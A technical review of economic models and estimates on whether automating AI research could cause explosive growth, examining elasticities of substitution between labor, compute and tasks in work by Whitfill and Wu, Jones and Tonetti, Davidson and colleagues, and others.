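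Whitfill and Wu use instrumental-variable estimates because some hidden change could have raised both wages and compute per employee. For example, if researchers became better at using compute, companies might pay them more and give them more chips. The estimates therefore use only the part of the price ratio predicted by local wages for skilled workers. Whitfill and Wu assume that these local wages affect a company's mix of inputs only by making labor more expensive.

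The estimates change little, but local wages predict the price ratio much less well when the equation includes training compute. The first-stage F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is 125 for raw compute and 9.9 for near-frontier experiments, just below the 10 that economists often treat as a minimum. The method also can't correct the way Whitfill and Wu constructed experiment compute, which is a serious problem for the near-frontier estimate.

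### The missing variation in experiments

Because experiment compute is always one third of training compute in these data, E is always x/3, and every company runs the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that their estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed a lot.

With E constant, the number of experiments per employee changes only when the number of employees does. The model's equation then simplifies to:

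ln H = σ × ln(p × training compute/w) + constant

The expression in parentheses is the cost of a frontier training run relative to a wage. If that cost tripled while a company's staff doubled, σ would be 0.63. If σ were zero, staff would never have grown, because people would be useless without more experiments. But by Whitfill and Wu's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic grew their staffs two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024, so an estimate near zero contradicts the model that produced it.

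The regression can still give such an estimate because it doesn't enforce the model's requirement that the coefficients on the price ratio (σ) and training compute (1 − σ) add up to 1. Whitfill and Wu estimate the two coefficients separately and use only the one on the price ratio. Because of how experiment compute is constructed, a coefficient of −0.10 shows only that companies had slightly more employees when labor was relatively expensive, at a given level of training compute, and not how many experiments they ran.

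Whitfill and Wu have said they would choose the near-frontier version if they had to pick one. They argue that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate, but it changed a great deal. This would be a reasonable test if they had measured experiment compute separately, but they calculated it from training compute. Any error in training compute therefore appears on both sides of the equation and can move the estimate even if raw compute is the right input.

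It is still reasonable to count near-frontier experiments, since larger models plausibly need larger experiments. σ may well be below 1 when we count experiments this way, but these data can't show that it is close to zero.

### Allowing for better algorithms

The raw-compute estimate counts the calculations a chip performs, which ignores that better algorithms let researchers learn more from each calculation. Effective compute therefore got cheaper much faster than chips did. Whitfill and Wu accepted this point when a commenter raised it. They assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, adjusted the price of compute accordingly, and got a σ of 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10.

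An estimate of 0.89 no longer shows that labor and compute are substitutes, because it is below 1. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless describe all their checks as "qualitatively similar" to the main results and say that every raw-compute version finds substitutes. That is wrong for this check, and the error matters because the model's conditions for an explosion change at a σ of 1.

The practical difference between 0.89 and 1 may be small. With equal weights and a fixed amount of effective compute, a σ of 0.89 would cap research at about 300 times today's pace. A σ one standard error lower would cap it at about 14 times, and a σ one standard error higher would leave practically no cap.

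There is also a reason to think that 0.89 is too low. If better algorithms make compute cheaper, they also make the company's existing chips count for more, so the quantity of compute needs the same adjustment as the price. The correct equation is:

ln(A × K/H) = σ × ln(A × w/p) + constant

Whitfill and Wu's adjusted equation includes algorithmic efficiency, A, only on the right side. We can estimate how much this matters by treating the data as steady trends. Their estimates of σ, 2.58 before the adjustment and 0.89 after it, would fit a company whose compute per employee grows 4.1-fold a year while compute becomes 1.7 times cheaper relative to wages. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, it grows 2.8-fold a year. With A on both sides, effective compute per employee grows 11.7-fold a year and effective compute becomes 4.9 times cheaper relative to wages, which gives a σ of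 about 1.5.

This calculation is rough because real companies don't follow steady trends. But adding the same trend to both sides moves an estimate above 1 closer to 1 and can't take it below 1. So the adjustment makes labor and compute look less substitutable than 2.58 suggests, but not like complements.

### When complements don't prevent an explosion

If better algorithms let the same compute run more experiments, the conditions for an explosion change too. The original conditions assume that better algorithms multiply the number of AI researchers but not the supply of experiments. Davidson's reply to Erdil and Barnett assumed instead that each doubling of efficiency doubles both inputs, so research effort doubles whatever σ is. The 0.89 estimate also assumes that better algorithms allow more experiments with the same compute, so we can't conclude from it that compute would prevent an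 explosion.

Efficiency might not improve equally fast for both inputs. Companies use most experiment compute to train models, whereas using AI models as researchers takes compute to run them. A trick that reduces the compute needed to run a finished model may not reduce the compute needed for experiments.

The online discussion of Whitfill and Wu's paper produced a more general model to deal with this. It has two kinds of algorithmic progress, one that yields more AI researchers and another that yields more experiments from the same chips. Research effort produces both, but ideas may run out faster for one than for the other.

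Suppose λ is 0.8 for both AI researchers and experiments. If β is 0.5 for AI researchers and 1 for experiments, then r is 1.6 for AI researchers and 0.8 for experiments. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually grows only as fast as the supply of experiments. Growth in that supply keeps slowing, so no explosion occurs. If σ is above 1, the growing number of AI researchers can cause an explosion without more experiments.

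If β for experiments is instead 0.7, r is about 1.1. Experiments still improve more slowly than AI researchers and still hold research back if σ is below 1. But their growth now accelerates, so an explosion occurs whatever σ is. Complementarity therefore prevents an explosion only if progress on one of the inputs would slow down over time. Whitfill and Wu accepted this argument and said it changed their view.

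It is less clear that the argument works for near-frontier experiments, because better algorithms don't let a company run more of them if the frontier model improves just as fast. A company could avoid this by not training more capable models for a while and using better algorithms to reproduce today's models with less and less compute. Each experiment at that level would then need less compute.

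If a company kept its frontier models at their current size, it could get vast numbers of AI researchers at today's level of ability. But it might not be able to use them to make much smarter ones, because that would eventually require training a larger model.

### Static formulas and growth over time

Some critics think a CES function is the wrong tool for this question. It describes how the inputs available at one moment combine to produce research, whereas an explosion depends on discoveries making the same researchers and chips more productive over time. On this view, a low σ could mean that a company can't speed up its research this month by adding labor, but still be weak evidence about the next two years.

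The criticism applies to anyone who reads the ceiling of a CES function as a limit on how good software can become. It applies less to Whitfill and Wu, who put the CES function inside a law of motion in which discoveries increase the number of AI researchers. Their model still leaves out the effect of discoveries on the supply of experiments, the same omission described earlier.

The critics' proposed alternative also implicitly assumes an elasticity of substitution. It raises researchers and compute to constant powers and multiplies them together, which makes it a Cobb-Douglas function with a σ of 1.

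A law of motion can also have unrealistic timing. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a sudden increase in researchers speeds up progress with no delay for experiments to finish. Philip Trammell has suggested a formula in which research effort and existing software quality are complements, so that a huge number of new researchers couldn't improve the software immediately. This formula would require another elasticity, which would be even harder to estimate.

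*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) focuses on how long one pass through the feedback loop takes, which it calls the generation time. It finds that growth that reaches infinity in finite time is harder to achieve than recent economics-inspired models suggest, though growth can still be faster than exponential. If every round of improvement needs an experiment that takes at least a week, AI researchers can complete at most 52 rounds a year, however many researchers there are. The speed of chips could therefore limit progress even when there are enough chips to run every experiment researchers want.

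### An earlier estimate from computer vision

Before Whitfill and Wu's work, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) estimated how easily researchers and compute replace each other in two computer vision tasks, image classification and object detection. It compared published models, rather than looking at prices, to see how much better teams did with more compute or stronger researchers.

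Their data covered 151 models from 2012 to 2021. They measured each model's progress by how much it improved on the baseline models other researchers were using. To measure the strength of a team, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict from the authors' records how many citations a paper would get and the quality of its journal or conference.

In Whitfill and Wu's pooled data, 1 percent more compute went with 0.15 to 0.18 percent faster progress, and 1 percent more human capital with 0.28 to 0.30 percent faster progress. Across all their models, the estimates imply that a company should spend 29 to 44 percent of its research budget on compute. If σ is 1 and compute's weight is in that range, r would have to exceed a threshold between 1.4 and 1.8, depending on the weight, for an explosion to occur.

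These calculations assume a σ of 1, which Besiroglu and colleagues tested by adding a term for the squared difference between the logarithms of human capital and compute. This term would be zero if σ were 1, negative if the two inputs were complements, and positive if they were substitutes. Their estimates of σ clustered tightly around 1, and were slightly above it for the tasks with the most data.

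The added term comes from an approximation that is accurate only when σ is close to 1 or the ratio of the inputs doesn't vary much. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a σ of 1 fits the data than it is that other values don't fit. The estimate also differs from the labor–compute elasticity because it counts only the compute a team used to train the model it published, not the compute used in earlier experiments. So it measures whether a stronger team can make up for a smaller training run, in a field where teams could usually read each other's papers and copy what worked.

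Still, it has an advantage over Whitfill and Wu's estimates, because it compares teams that worked at about the same time and measures what they achieved. Whitfill and Wu have to infer the value of compute from what companies were willing to buy.

### Experiments that could measure the elasticity

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Whitfill argue that further statistical work on existing data would add little. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much progress each makes. Random budgets would remove the main problem with company data, which is that compute, wages and research methods all changed together.

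They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs work in large ones, which would show how large x is and whether researchers need near-frontier experiments. A third set of experiments would measure how much software progress comes from better data, since progress that depends on new data may be harder for AI researchers to speed up by themselves. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that tests at the frontier would need as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do them.

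In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, described Whitfill and Wu's findings as inconclusive but offered no newer estimate. They thought the ideal experiment would give teams random amounts of both labor and experiment compute. Because that is expensive, they suggested using AI labor in place of human labor. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

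The survey would be easy to run, but asking managers about a doubled input would reveal little about σ. With equal weights and constant returns to scale, doubling the researchers would increase progress by 38 percent if σ is 0.7, by 41 percent if it is 1, and by 47 percent if it is 2.58. Managers can't guess that precisely. A tenfold increase would be more informative, since it would multiply progress by 2.4, 3.2 or 4.6 at the same three elasticities. Randomized experiments would also need large differences between budgets, for the same reason. This is another reason to use AI labor, because a company can give one team ten times as many AI researchers without hiring anybody.

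*TasteVal* (October 2026) reports something close to such an experiment. It tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, and expresses their skill as a compute multiplier. In one test, Anthropic's Opus 5.0 worked at three levels of reasoning effort. In a fourth setting, the software made it keep thinking between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The compute multiplier rose with the amount of thinking across the four settings.

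More thinking evidently helped the model get more out of its experiments. We would expect this if labor can replace some compute, but it would also happen with any σ above zero, as long as labor isn't already abundant. Estimating σ requires knowing how quickly the gains shrink as thinking increases while experiment compute stays fixed, and four settings of one model aren't enough to determine that.

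METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has proposed a related measure called the "expenditure horizon" (METR 2026). This is the budget at which people start to make more progress than an AI agent for the same money, counting the cost of labor, tokens and experiment compute. METR's example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It found that each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. The expenditure horizon doesn't separate labor from experiment compute, so it can't be used to estimate how easily one replaces the other.

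Cunningham and colleagues do not need σ because they ask only whether progress is accelerating now. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, made research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point since the launch of coding agents is 9 percent, and they think it has been rising. If it reaches 15 percent, σ will still affect how long the acceleration lasts, because a shortage of experiment compute reduces the gain from better AI faster when σ is lower.

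## Tasks that are not automated: Jones and Tonetti, and the reply of Davidson and co-authors

Whitfill and Wu assume that AI will eventually do everything a researcher does, so in their model only a shortage of experiment compute can limit research. Other economists assume that AI does some of the work and people do the rest. How much the human tasks slow growth depends on the task elasticity and on how quickly AI takes over those tasks.

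### Growth when some tasks are hard to improve

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treats AI as the latest stage in more than 200 years of automation, which includes electricity, engines and semiconductors. In the paper's model, the economy combines many tasks, some done by machines and the others by people. The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1.

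Suppose σ is 0.5 and spending is split equally between two tasks, one done by machines and the other by people. If the machines become 100 times more productive, total output rises to 1.98 times its original level, just short of the ceiling of 2. The machines' task then accounts for only 1 percent of spending, because its output has become cheap. Doubling the machines' productivity again would raise total output by only half a percent, so further growth depends almost entirely on the task that people do.

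The same reasoning applies to the production of ideas. Aghion and colleagues accept that growth could explode if AI completely automated the production of both goods and ideas. Until then, the tasks that are hardest to improve limit growth, however well AI does the others.

Growth has nevertheless been steady for more than a century, because machines have kept taking over new tasks. Benjamin Jones and Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, describe a "tug of war" between two kinds of progress. (Benjamin Jones also wrote the 2017 paper with Charles Jones and Philippe Aghion.) When σ is below 1, better machines reduce capital's share of income, while machines that replace people at new tasks raise it. If the two effects balance, the economy can grow steadily even if all technological progress is in machines.

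### How Jones and Tonetti measured past automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti tried to measure how much this process has contributed to growth in the United States. In their model, firms use machines or people for each task, whichever is cheaper. A firm automates a task when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterward, because machines keep getting better at the task and people mostly don't.

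Jones and Tonetti take most of their data from official US productivity statistics, which cover private business from 1950 to 2023. These statistics don't show which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that were essential both in 1950 and today, and to estimate how far firms had automated each one at various dates. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, firms automated 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 4.2 percent in the computer industry.

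Jones and Tonetti assume a task elasticity of 0.3. They base it on estimates of the capital–labor elasticity, including a mean of 0.3 from a meta-analysis and Oberfield and Raval's range of 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper bounds, because the capital–labor elasticity also includes the effect of new automation. This is a legitimate way to borrow an estimate, but we can't tell from an upper bound how far below it the true value lies.

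They also point out that the share of US business income going to computers fell from about 4.3 percent in the late 1990s to 3.0 percent, although a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If tasks were substitutes, we would expect the share to have risen, especially since computers took over new tasks during this period. But the figures come from a 2024 data release, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI chips.

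The elasticity σ and the rate of automation together determine how much growth comes from automation. If firms each year automate x percent of the tasks people still do, moving people to the remaining tasks raises the productivity of labor in the CES function by x/(1 − σ) percent a year. With x = 1.7 and σ = 0.3, that is 2.4 percent. Measured growth was 2.3 percent, so people getting better at their tasks and all other improvements together contributed about −0.1 percentage points. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

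Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but firms had automated no new tasks after 1950. At least 87 percent of productivity growth in private business would have disappeared. The figure is 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and 134 percent if σ is 0.5, in which case productivity would have fallen.

This result depends at least as much on ChatGPT's estimates as on σ. If firms automated tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, machines would have improved 0.1 points a year faster than people, and automation would explain very little. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The task list also excludes work that didn't exist in 1950, such as maintaining websites, so the 81 percent figure covers only the tasks of the 1950s.

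### The value of infinite software

Jones and Tonetti illustrate complementarity by asking what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of total income, output rises by a factor of:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

This is the ceiling for a fixed input whose weight is 1 − s. Software makes up about 2 percent of US output, so with a σ of 0.3, infinite software would raise output by 0.9 percent. For all cognitive work, which they put at a third of output, the gain is about 19 percent with the same σ. That gain would be 50 percent with a σ of 0.5, the same as in Barnett's pessimistic case before anyone changes jobs, and 238 percent with a σ of 0.75.

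Charles Jones (2026) makes the argument less formally in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers invert matrices at enormous speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert, and growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks. He also says complementarity could make the harms of AI arrive before the benefits, because strengthening one link in a chain may achieve little, while breaking one can be very costly, for example if someone uses AI to hack the financial system.

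In a talk in May 2026, Jones said infinite software would make the economy 2 percent richer, using the rule that the gain from having an infinite amount of a task equals the task's share of output. That rule is correct only when σ is 0.5. He also mentioned radiologists, who are more numerous and better paid than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training them. Radiologists do more than read scans, so automating part of their work can make the rest more valuable.

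None of these calculations accounts for infinite software speeding up research. An economy that is only 2 percent richer at first could still grow much faster later if the software helps invent better machines.

### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti built a model in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. For simplicity, the model assumes that research uses the same mix of inputs as the rest of the economy. This means that automation can't advance faster in AI research than in nursing or construction. It also means that a σ of 0.3, chosen mainly from studies of workers and equipment, applies to research tasks.

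They ran the model with machines improving at the historical rate for private business, and again with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry. The elasticity is 0.3 in both cases.

| | Private business | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in 2040 | About 2.2% | Nearly 10% |
| Income per person in 2040, compared with past trend | 1.03 times | 2.4 times |
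| Income per person in 2060, compared with past trend | 1.13 times | Infinite, if no task needs people forever |

Jones and Tonetti also varied what happens to the last human tasks. If people always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. If machines take over every task, growth explodes. In their baseline, the human share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. With the private-business rate, these three futures look the same for about 75 years, so we might not be able to tell from economic data for decades which one we are in.

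Whether growth explodes in the baseline depends on a number they call Φ (phi). If total output rises by 1 percent, research receives 1 percent more resources, and output per person eventually rises by Φ percent as a result. If Φ is above 1, each round of growth causes a larger one. Φ is 2.06 for the computer industry and 0.95 for private business. With a Φ below 1, long-run growth in output per person is:

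Φ × (population growth)/(1 − Φ)

With population growth of 1 percent and a Φ of 0.95, this is 19 percent a year. So even without an explosion, growth would eventually be far faster than today's, although the economy would approach that rate very slowly.

Small errors matter when Φ is so close to 1. Jones and Tonetti say capital's long-run share of income is 0.36, but their formula gives 0.41 with the parameter they list. A share of 0.41 would raise Φ to 1.14 and produce an explosion. Their simulations and another parameter printed next to the first both agree with 0.36, so Jones and Tonetti probably swapped the two numbers.

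### How much the elasticity matters in these simulations

Jones and Tonetti have changed their elasticity several times. In January 2026 they used 0.5, which gave a Φ of 1.40 and an eventual explosion. In March they used 0.3. By July they were using 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026).

The change from 0.5 to 0.3 helped move Φ from above 1 to below it but made little difference to projected output over the next few decades. The January draft put output per person 4 percent above trend in 2040 and 19 percent above it in 2060, while the March draft put it 3 percent and 13 percent above. Jones and Tonetti calculated that even with a Φ of 1.40, income would take about 178 years to become infinite if growth started at 1.4 percent a year. Changing how fast machines improve has a far larger effect, as the table shows.

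They also give an approximate formula for Φ that includes both the elasticity and the automation rate:

Φ = [0.5% + x/(1 − σ)]/3%

The 0.5 percent is the rate at which people improve, and 3 percent is the economy's initial growth rate, including population growth. Φ exceeds 1 if x is more than 2.5% × (1 − σ). If σ is 0.5, firms would have to automate more than 1.25 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. If σ is 0.3, the threshold is 1.75 percent, just above the historical rate of 1.7 percent.

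If σ is zero, the threshold is only 2.5 percent. The computer industry has automated its tasks faster than that, so automation at its pace would make growth explode even if tasks couldn't replace each other at all. The formula uses today's growth rate and assumes that the human share of tasks keeps shrinking toward zero. Under these assumptions, a low elasticity raises the speed of automation needed for an explosion but doesn't rule one out.

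### An explosion condition made of feedback loops

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) allow automation to advance at different speeds in different kinds of research. In one feedback loop, better software increases the number of AI researchers, who can then improve chips, which can run still more AI researchers. In another, economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, in the strict sense, if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research.

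The strength of each loop depends on the returns to research, r, introduced earlier. Davidson and colleagues set r at about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for the general economy. Their main condition assumes that σ between tasks is 1. In that case, if AI does a share f of the tasks in a research field, 1 percent more AI labor raises research effort in that field by f percent, which eventually improves the field's technology by r × f percent.

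The supply of AI labor depends on software efficiency, hardware efficiency and spending on chips. Growth accelerates if 1 percent more AI labor leads to improvements that add more than another 1 percent. A simplified version of the condition is:

1 × f(software) + 5 × f(hardware) + economic loop > 1

If capital's share of income is one third, the economic loop adds about 1.5 times the share of tasks automated in the rest of the economy, counting both ordinary production and general research. The table applies this simplified condition to several cases.

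| What AI automates | Software | Hardware | Economic loop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software research and nothing else | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20% of hardware research and nothing else | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 13.4% of everything | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| All software research and 5% of everything else | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 1.32 |

The first three rows match the thresholds that Davidson and colleagues report: about 100 percent of software research alone, 20 percent of hardware research alone, or 13 percent of tasks everywhere. The last row is the case they simulate, in which income becomes infinite within six years.

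Hardware has such a large effect because its returns are high. Its loop supplies two thirds of the total when AI automates 13.4 percent of everything. If r for hardware were 2.5 instead of 5, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise to 20 percent. An r of 5 reflects several decades of semiconductor progress, and chips might become harder to improve as they approach physical limits. A better chip design also does little until somebody builds a factory for it, so the time needed for construction could delay an explosion without changing the condition for one.

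The software loop on its own is exactly at the threshold, so whether it crosses the threshold depends on r, which nobody has measured precisely. An r of 0.83, the estimate for the chess engine Stockfish, would be too low. But if AI also automates 5 percent of everything else, r for software has to exceed only about 0.68.

### How fast automation must advance when tasks are complements

The low thresholds depend on a σ of 1. At that value, if AI does 20 percent of the tasks, a thousandfold increase in AI labor raises research effort fourfold, and a millionfold increase raises it 16-fold. If σ is 0.3, even unlimited AI labor raises research effort by only 38 percent, because people still have to do the other 80 percent of the tasks. If σ is 0.7, unlimited AI labor roughly doubles research effort. A fixed automated share of 20 percent, or of 13 percent everywhere, therefore can't sustain an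 explosion when tasks are complements.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if the automation of tasks advances quickly enough. We can work out how quickly from the ceiling on research output, which is proportional to the share of tasks that people still do, raised to the power −1/(1 − σ). When that share falls by 1 percent, the ceiling rises by about 1/(1 − σ) percent, or 1.4 percent if σ is 0.3.

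A field matches the growth of one with an automated share of f and a σ of 1 only if its research effort rises by f percent for each 1 percent increase in AI labor. This requires the human share of its tasks to fall by about f × (1 − σ) percent, where σ is the field's own value. The table shows the required fall for each tenfold increase in AI labor, if automation advances only in the fields named.

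| σ between tasks | Software research only | Hardware research only | Everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 37% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 28% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 21% | 14% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 13% | 9% |

For example, suppose σ is 0.3, people do half of the tasks in hardware research, and AI labor grows tenfold. The human share of tasks would have to fall from 50 to 36 percent, then to 26 percent after another tenfold increase, and so on. If automation stopped there, research effort would approach a ceiling and the explosion would end.

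A lower σ makes these requirements stricter, but not enormously. Reducing σ from 0.7 to 0.3 roughly doubles the required fall for hardware research. The software-only case is much more demanding. With a σ of 0.3, AI would have to take over four fifths of the tasks people still do every time AI labor grew tenfold. This would be easy if AI were about to automate software research completely, but very hard if a few tasks, such as deciding which results to trust, could not be automated for years.

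How fast automation must proceed depends on how fast AI labor grows. Slow automation is enough if AI labor also grows slowly, though the explosion would then take longer. But if AI labor grew tenfold in a year while firms automated only 1.7 percent of human tasks, AI labor would be concentrated on tasks that no longer limited research. AI labor could keep growing for a while, but the loops would be far too weak to sustain an explosion.

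### The disagreement about speed

Jones and Tonetti assume complements and predict slow growth, while Davidson and colleagues assume a σ of 1 and predict explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti's own equations suggest that complementarity isn't the main difference between the two models, although Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the wider disagreement between economists and AI optimists to economists' belief in weak links.

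In their baseline, capital's share of income stays at about 36 percent, because firms automate new tasks fast enough to offset the falling cost of old ones. A 1 percent increase in the work machines can do therefore keeps raising output by about 0.36 percent. In the long run, the economy responds to better machines as if σ were 1 and machines had a weight of 0.36, even though σ between tasks is only 0.3. That is well above the 13 percent that Davidson and colleagues need.

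Their assumptions about the returns to research differ much more. In Jones and Tonetti, each doubling of cumulative research produces about 1.4 doublings of machine productivity in the private-business case and 3.3 in the computer-industry case. For Davidson and colleagues, the corresponding figure for AI labor is 6, because software doubles once and hardware five times. The comparison is rough, since Jones and Tonetti's machines include tractors and buildings as well as computers. But the difference in returns explains why similar feedback loops lead to a slow acceleration in one model and an explosion within six years in the other.

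The central question is whether the machines that replace people will improve like computers or like machines in general. If AI can control robots well enough, progress in chips and software could quickly spread to physical work. If each kind of physical work needs its own equipment, testing and regulation, the historical rate for private business may be a better guide. Jones gives self-driving cars as an example of slow automation, as robot cars completed a desert race more than 20 years ago, in 2005.

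Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker by around 2030, and economic growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13 percent. Bayesian Investor accepts the model's structure and thinks earlier automation alone would produce the faster growth. Once people no longer do any essential task, the elasticity between human and automated tasks stops mattering.

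If firms kept automating 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks a year, it would take 173 years to go from 81 to 99 percent automation. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2 percent, it would take 70 years. To go from 81 percent in 2023 to 99 percent in 2030, firms would have to automate about 42 percent of the remaining tasks a year.

Bayesian Investor's evidence for such a sudden change includes METR's tests, in which AI systems have completed longer and longer tasks. Those tests cover work on computers, so they are better evidence for fast automation of software research than of nursing or electrical work. Bayesian Investor argues that the trend will extend to physical tasks because robot software can now learn many skills and the remaining problems are mostly ordinary hardware engineering. This forecast about robots may be right, but it doesn't follow from any value of σ.

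Jones and Tonetti's data have the opposite weakness, because they end in 2023 at the latest, before AI agents did much research, and so can't show whether automation has sped up since. Their model also forces research and the rest of the economy to automate at the same pace, so it can't represent the case Davidson and colleagues simulate, in which AI does all software research and only 5 percent of everything else. An economist could accept a σ of 0.3 for the whole economy and still think that case is plausible.

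### Neither model settles the compute question

In this debate, "bottleneck" means a task that AI can't do, whereas Erdil, Barnett, Whitfill and Wu meant a shortage of chips for experiments. Jones and Tonetti's model has no separate input for experiments, because its researchers buy whatever they need with a share of the economy's output. Davidson and colleagues include hardware, but in their software equation it increases the number of AI researchers, not the number of experiments.

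Adding experiment compute could reverse their result. Suppose AI does all software research and 5 percent of everything else, which gave a total of 1.32. If experiment compute has half the weight in software research, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 1, and better software doesn't reduce the compute an experiment needs, then the software loop falls from 1 to 0.5. Better chips and higher spending allow more experiments, which adds 0.16, but the total is then 0.99, just too low for an explosion.

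If labor and experiment compute were complements, software would eventually improve only as fast as the supply of chips allowed, and the total would fall to about 0.65. More automation in hardware research could still raise the total above 1, because hardware progress supplies chips for experiments as well as for AI researchers. If better software let researchers run proportionally more experiments on the same chips, the total would return to 1.32 regardless of the elasticity between labor and compute.

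## How growth models choose the elasticity between research tasks

Jones and Tonetti chose a task elasticity of 0.3 from studies of workers and equipment. Other models use values as high as 0.67, often from the same kind of study. Nobody has estimated the elasticity between tasks in AI research, as Tadepalli acknowledges in his October 2026 paper. He took his value of 0.61 from a model of the whole economy, where it was based on estimates for capital and labor.

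### The values in use

Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model estimates the time between AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model's core is three CES functions, one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Tadepalli gives the model's task elasticity as 0.67 and says it draws on estimates for capital and labor.

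Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, set the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the tasks that produce goods at 0.5, and call their parameters "standard in the literature". In their business-as-usual scenario, firms automate 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Long-run growth is that rate divided by 1 − σ, or 2 percent a year. With a σ of 0.67, it would be 3 percent. But when AI can do every task, growth in their model settles at 18 percent a year whatever σ is, because no human tasks remain to hold output back.

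*GATE* (2025), a model by Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea and colleagues at Epoch AI, simulates how investment in AI could affect the world economy. It uses a σ of 0.61 between labor tasks, which people or "digital workers" can do.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models AI research with two elasticities, one between coding tasks and one between coding labor and experiment compute. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the substitution parameter ρ is about −2 for the first and −0.15 for the second, so σ is about 0.33 and 0.87. The 0.87 comes from judgments about how research would go with, for example, ten times the compute or unlimited labor, though it happens to equal the top of Knoblach and colleagues' range for capital and labor.

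In a simpler model, Thomas Kwa, who wrote the METR note, replaced these values with 0 for tasks, to be conservative, and 1 for labor and compute. The choice of 1 makes progress faster, but he argues that it matters little because the ratio of labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he studies. With equal weights, ten times as much labor raises research output 3.2-fold if σ is 1 and 2.9-fold if σ is 0.87. A hundred times as much labor raises it 10-fold and 6.8-fold respectively, so his argument is weaker at the upper end of that range.

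| Model | Inputs | σ | Basis for the value | From capital–labor data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Tasks | 0.67 | Estimates for the whole economy | Yes |
| Korinek and Suh | Tasks, in producing goods | 0.5 | Earlier literature | Yes, according to Tadepalli |
| *GATE* | Labor tasks, in producing goods | 0.61 | Knoblach and colleagues' range | Yes |
| AI Futures Project | Coding tasks | 0.33 | METR cites no data for it | Unclear |
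| AI Futures Project | Coding labor and experiment compute | 0.87 | Judgments about AI research | No |
| METR | AI research tasks | 0 | Deliberately conservative | No |
| METR | Research labor and compute | 1 | Judgment | No |
| Tadepalli | AI research tasks | 0.61 | *GATE* | Yes, indirectly |

The task elasticities in the table imply very different limits on how much AI can raise output. If AI does half the tasks and AI labor is unlimited, output can rise at most 2-fold with a σ of 0, 4-fold with 0.5, 5.9-fold with 0.61 and 8-fold with 0.67. If AI does 99 percent of the tasks, the limits are 100-fold, 10,000-fold, about 134,000-fold and about 1-million-fold.

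### Where 0.61 comes from

*GATE* uses a default ρ of −0.65, which is a σ of 0.61. It converts the two ends of Knoblach and colleagues' range for σ, 0.45 and 0.87, to ρ and averages them, but the correct average is −0.69, or a σ of 0.59. Averaging the elasticities directly would have given a σ of 0.66.

The change of inputs is a bigger issue than the arithmetic. Knoblach and colleagues estimated how easily capital replaces labor, but GATE applies their estimates to the elasticity between labor tasks, which it sets at 0.61. GATE combines physical capital with the labor tasks in a Cobb-Douglas function, so its elasticity between capital and labor is exactly 1, a value that Knoblach and colleagues rejected.

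Tadepalli then applies the 0.61 to tasks in AI research, but GATE doesn't divide AI research into tasks. In GATE, progress in hardware and software depends on how much the economy spends on research, and AI can't automate that research.

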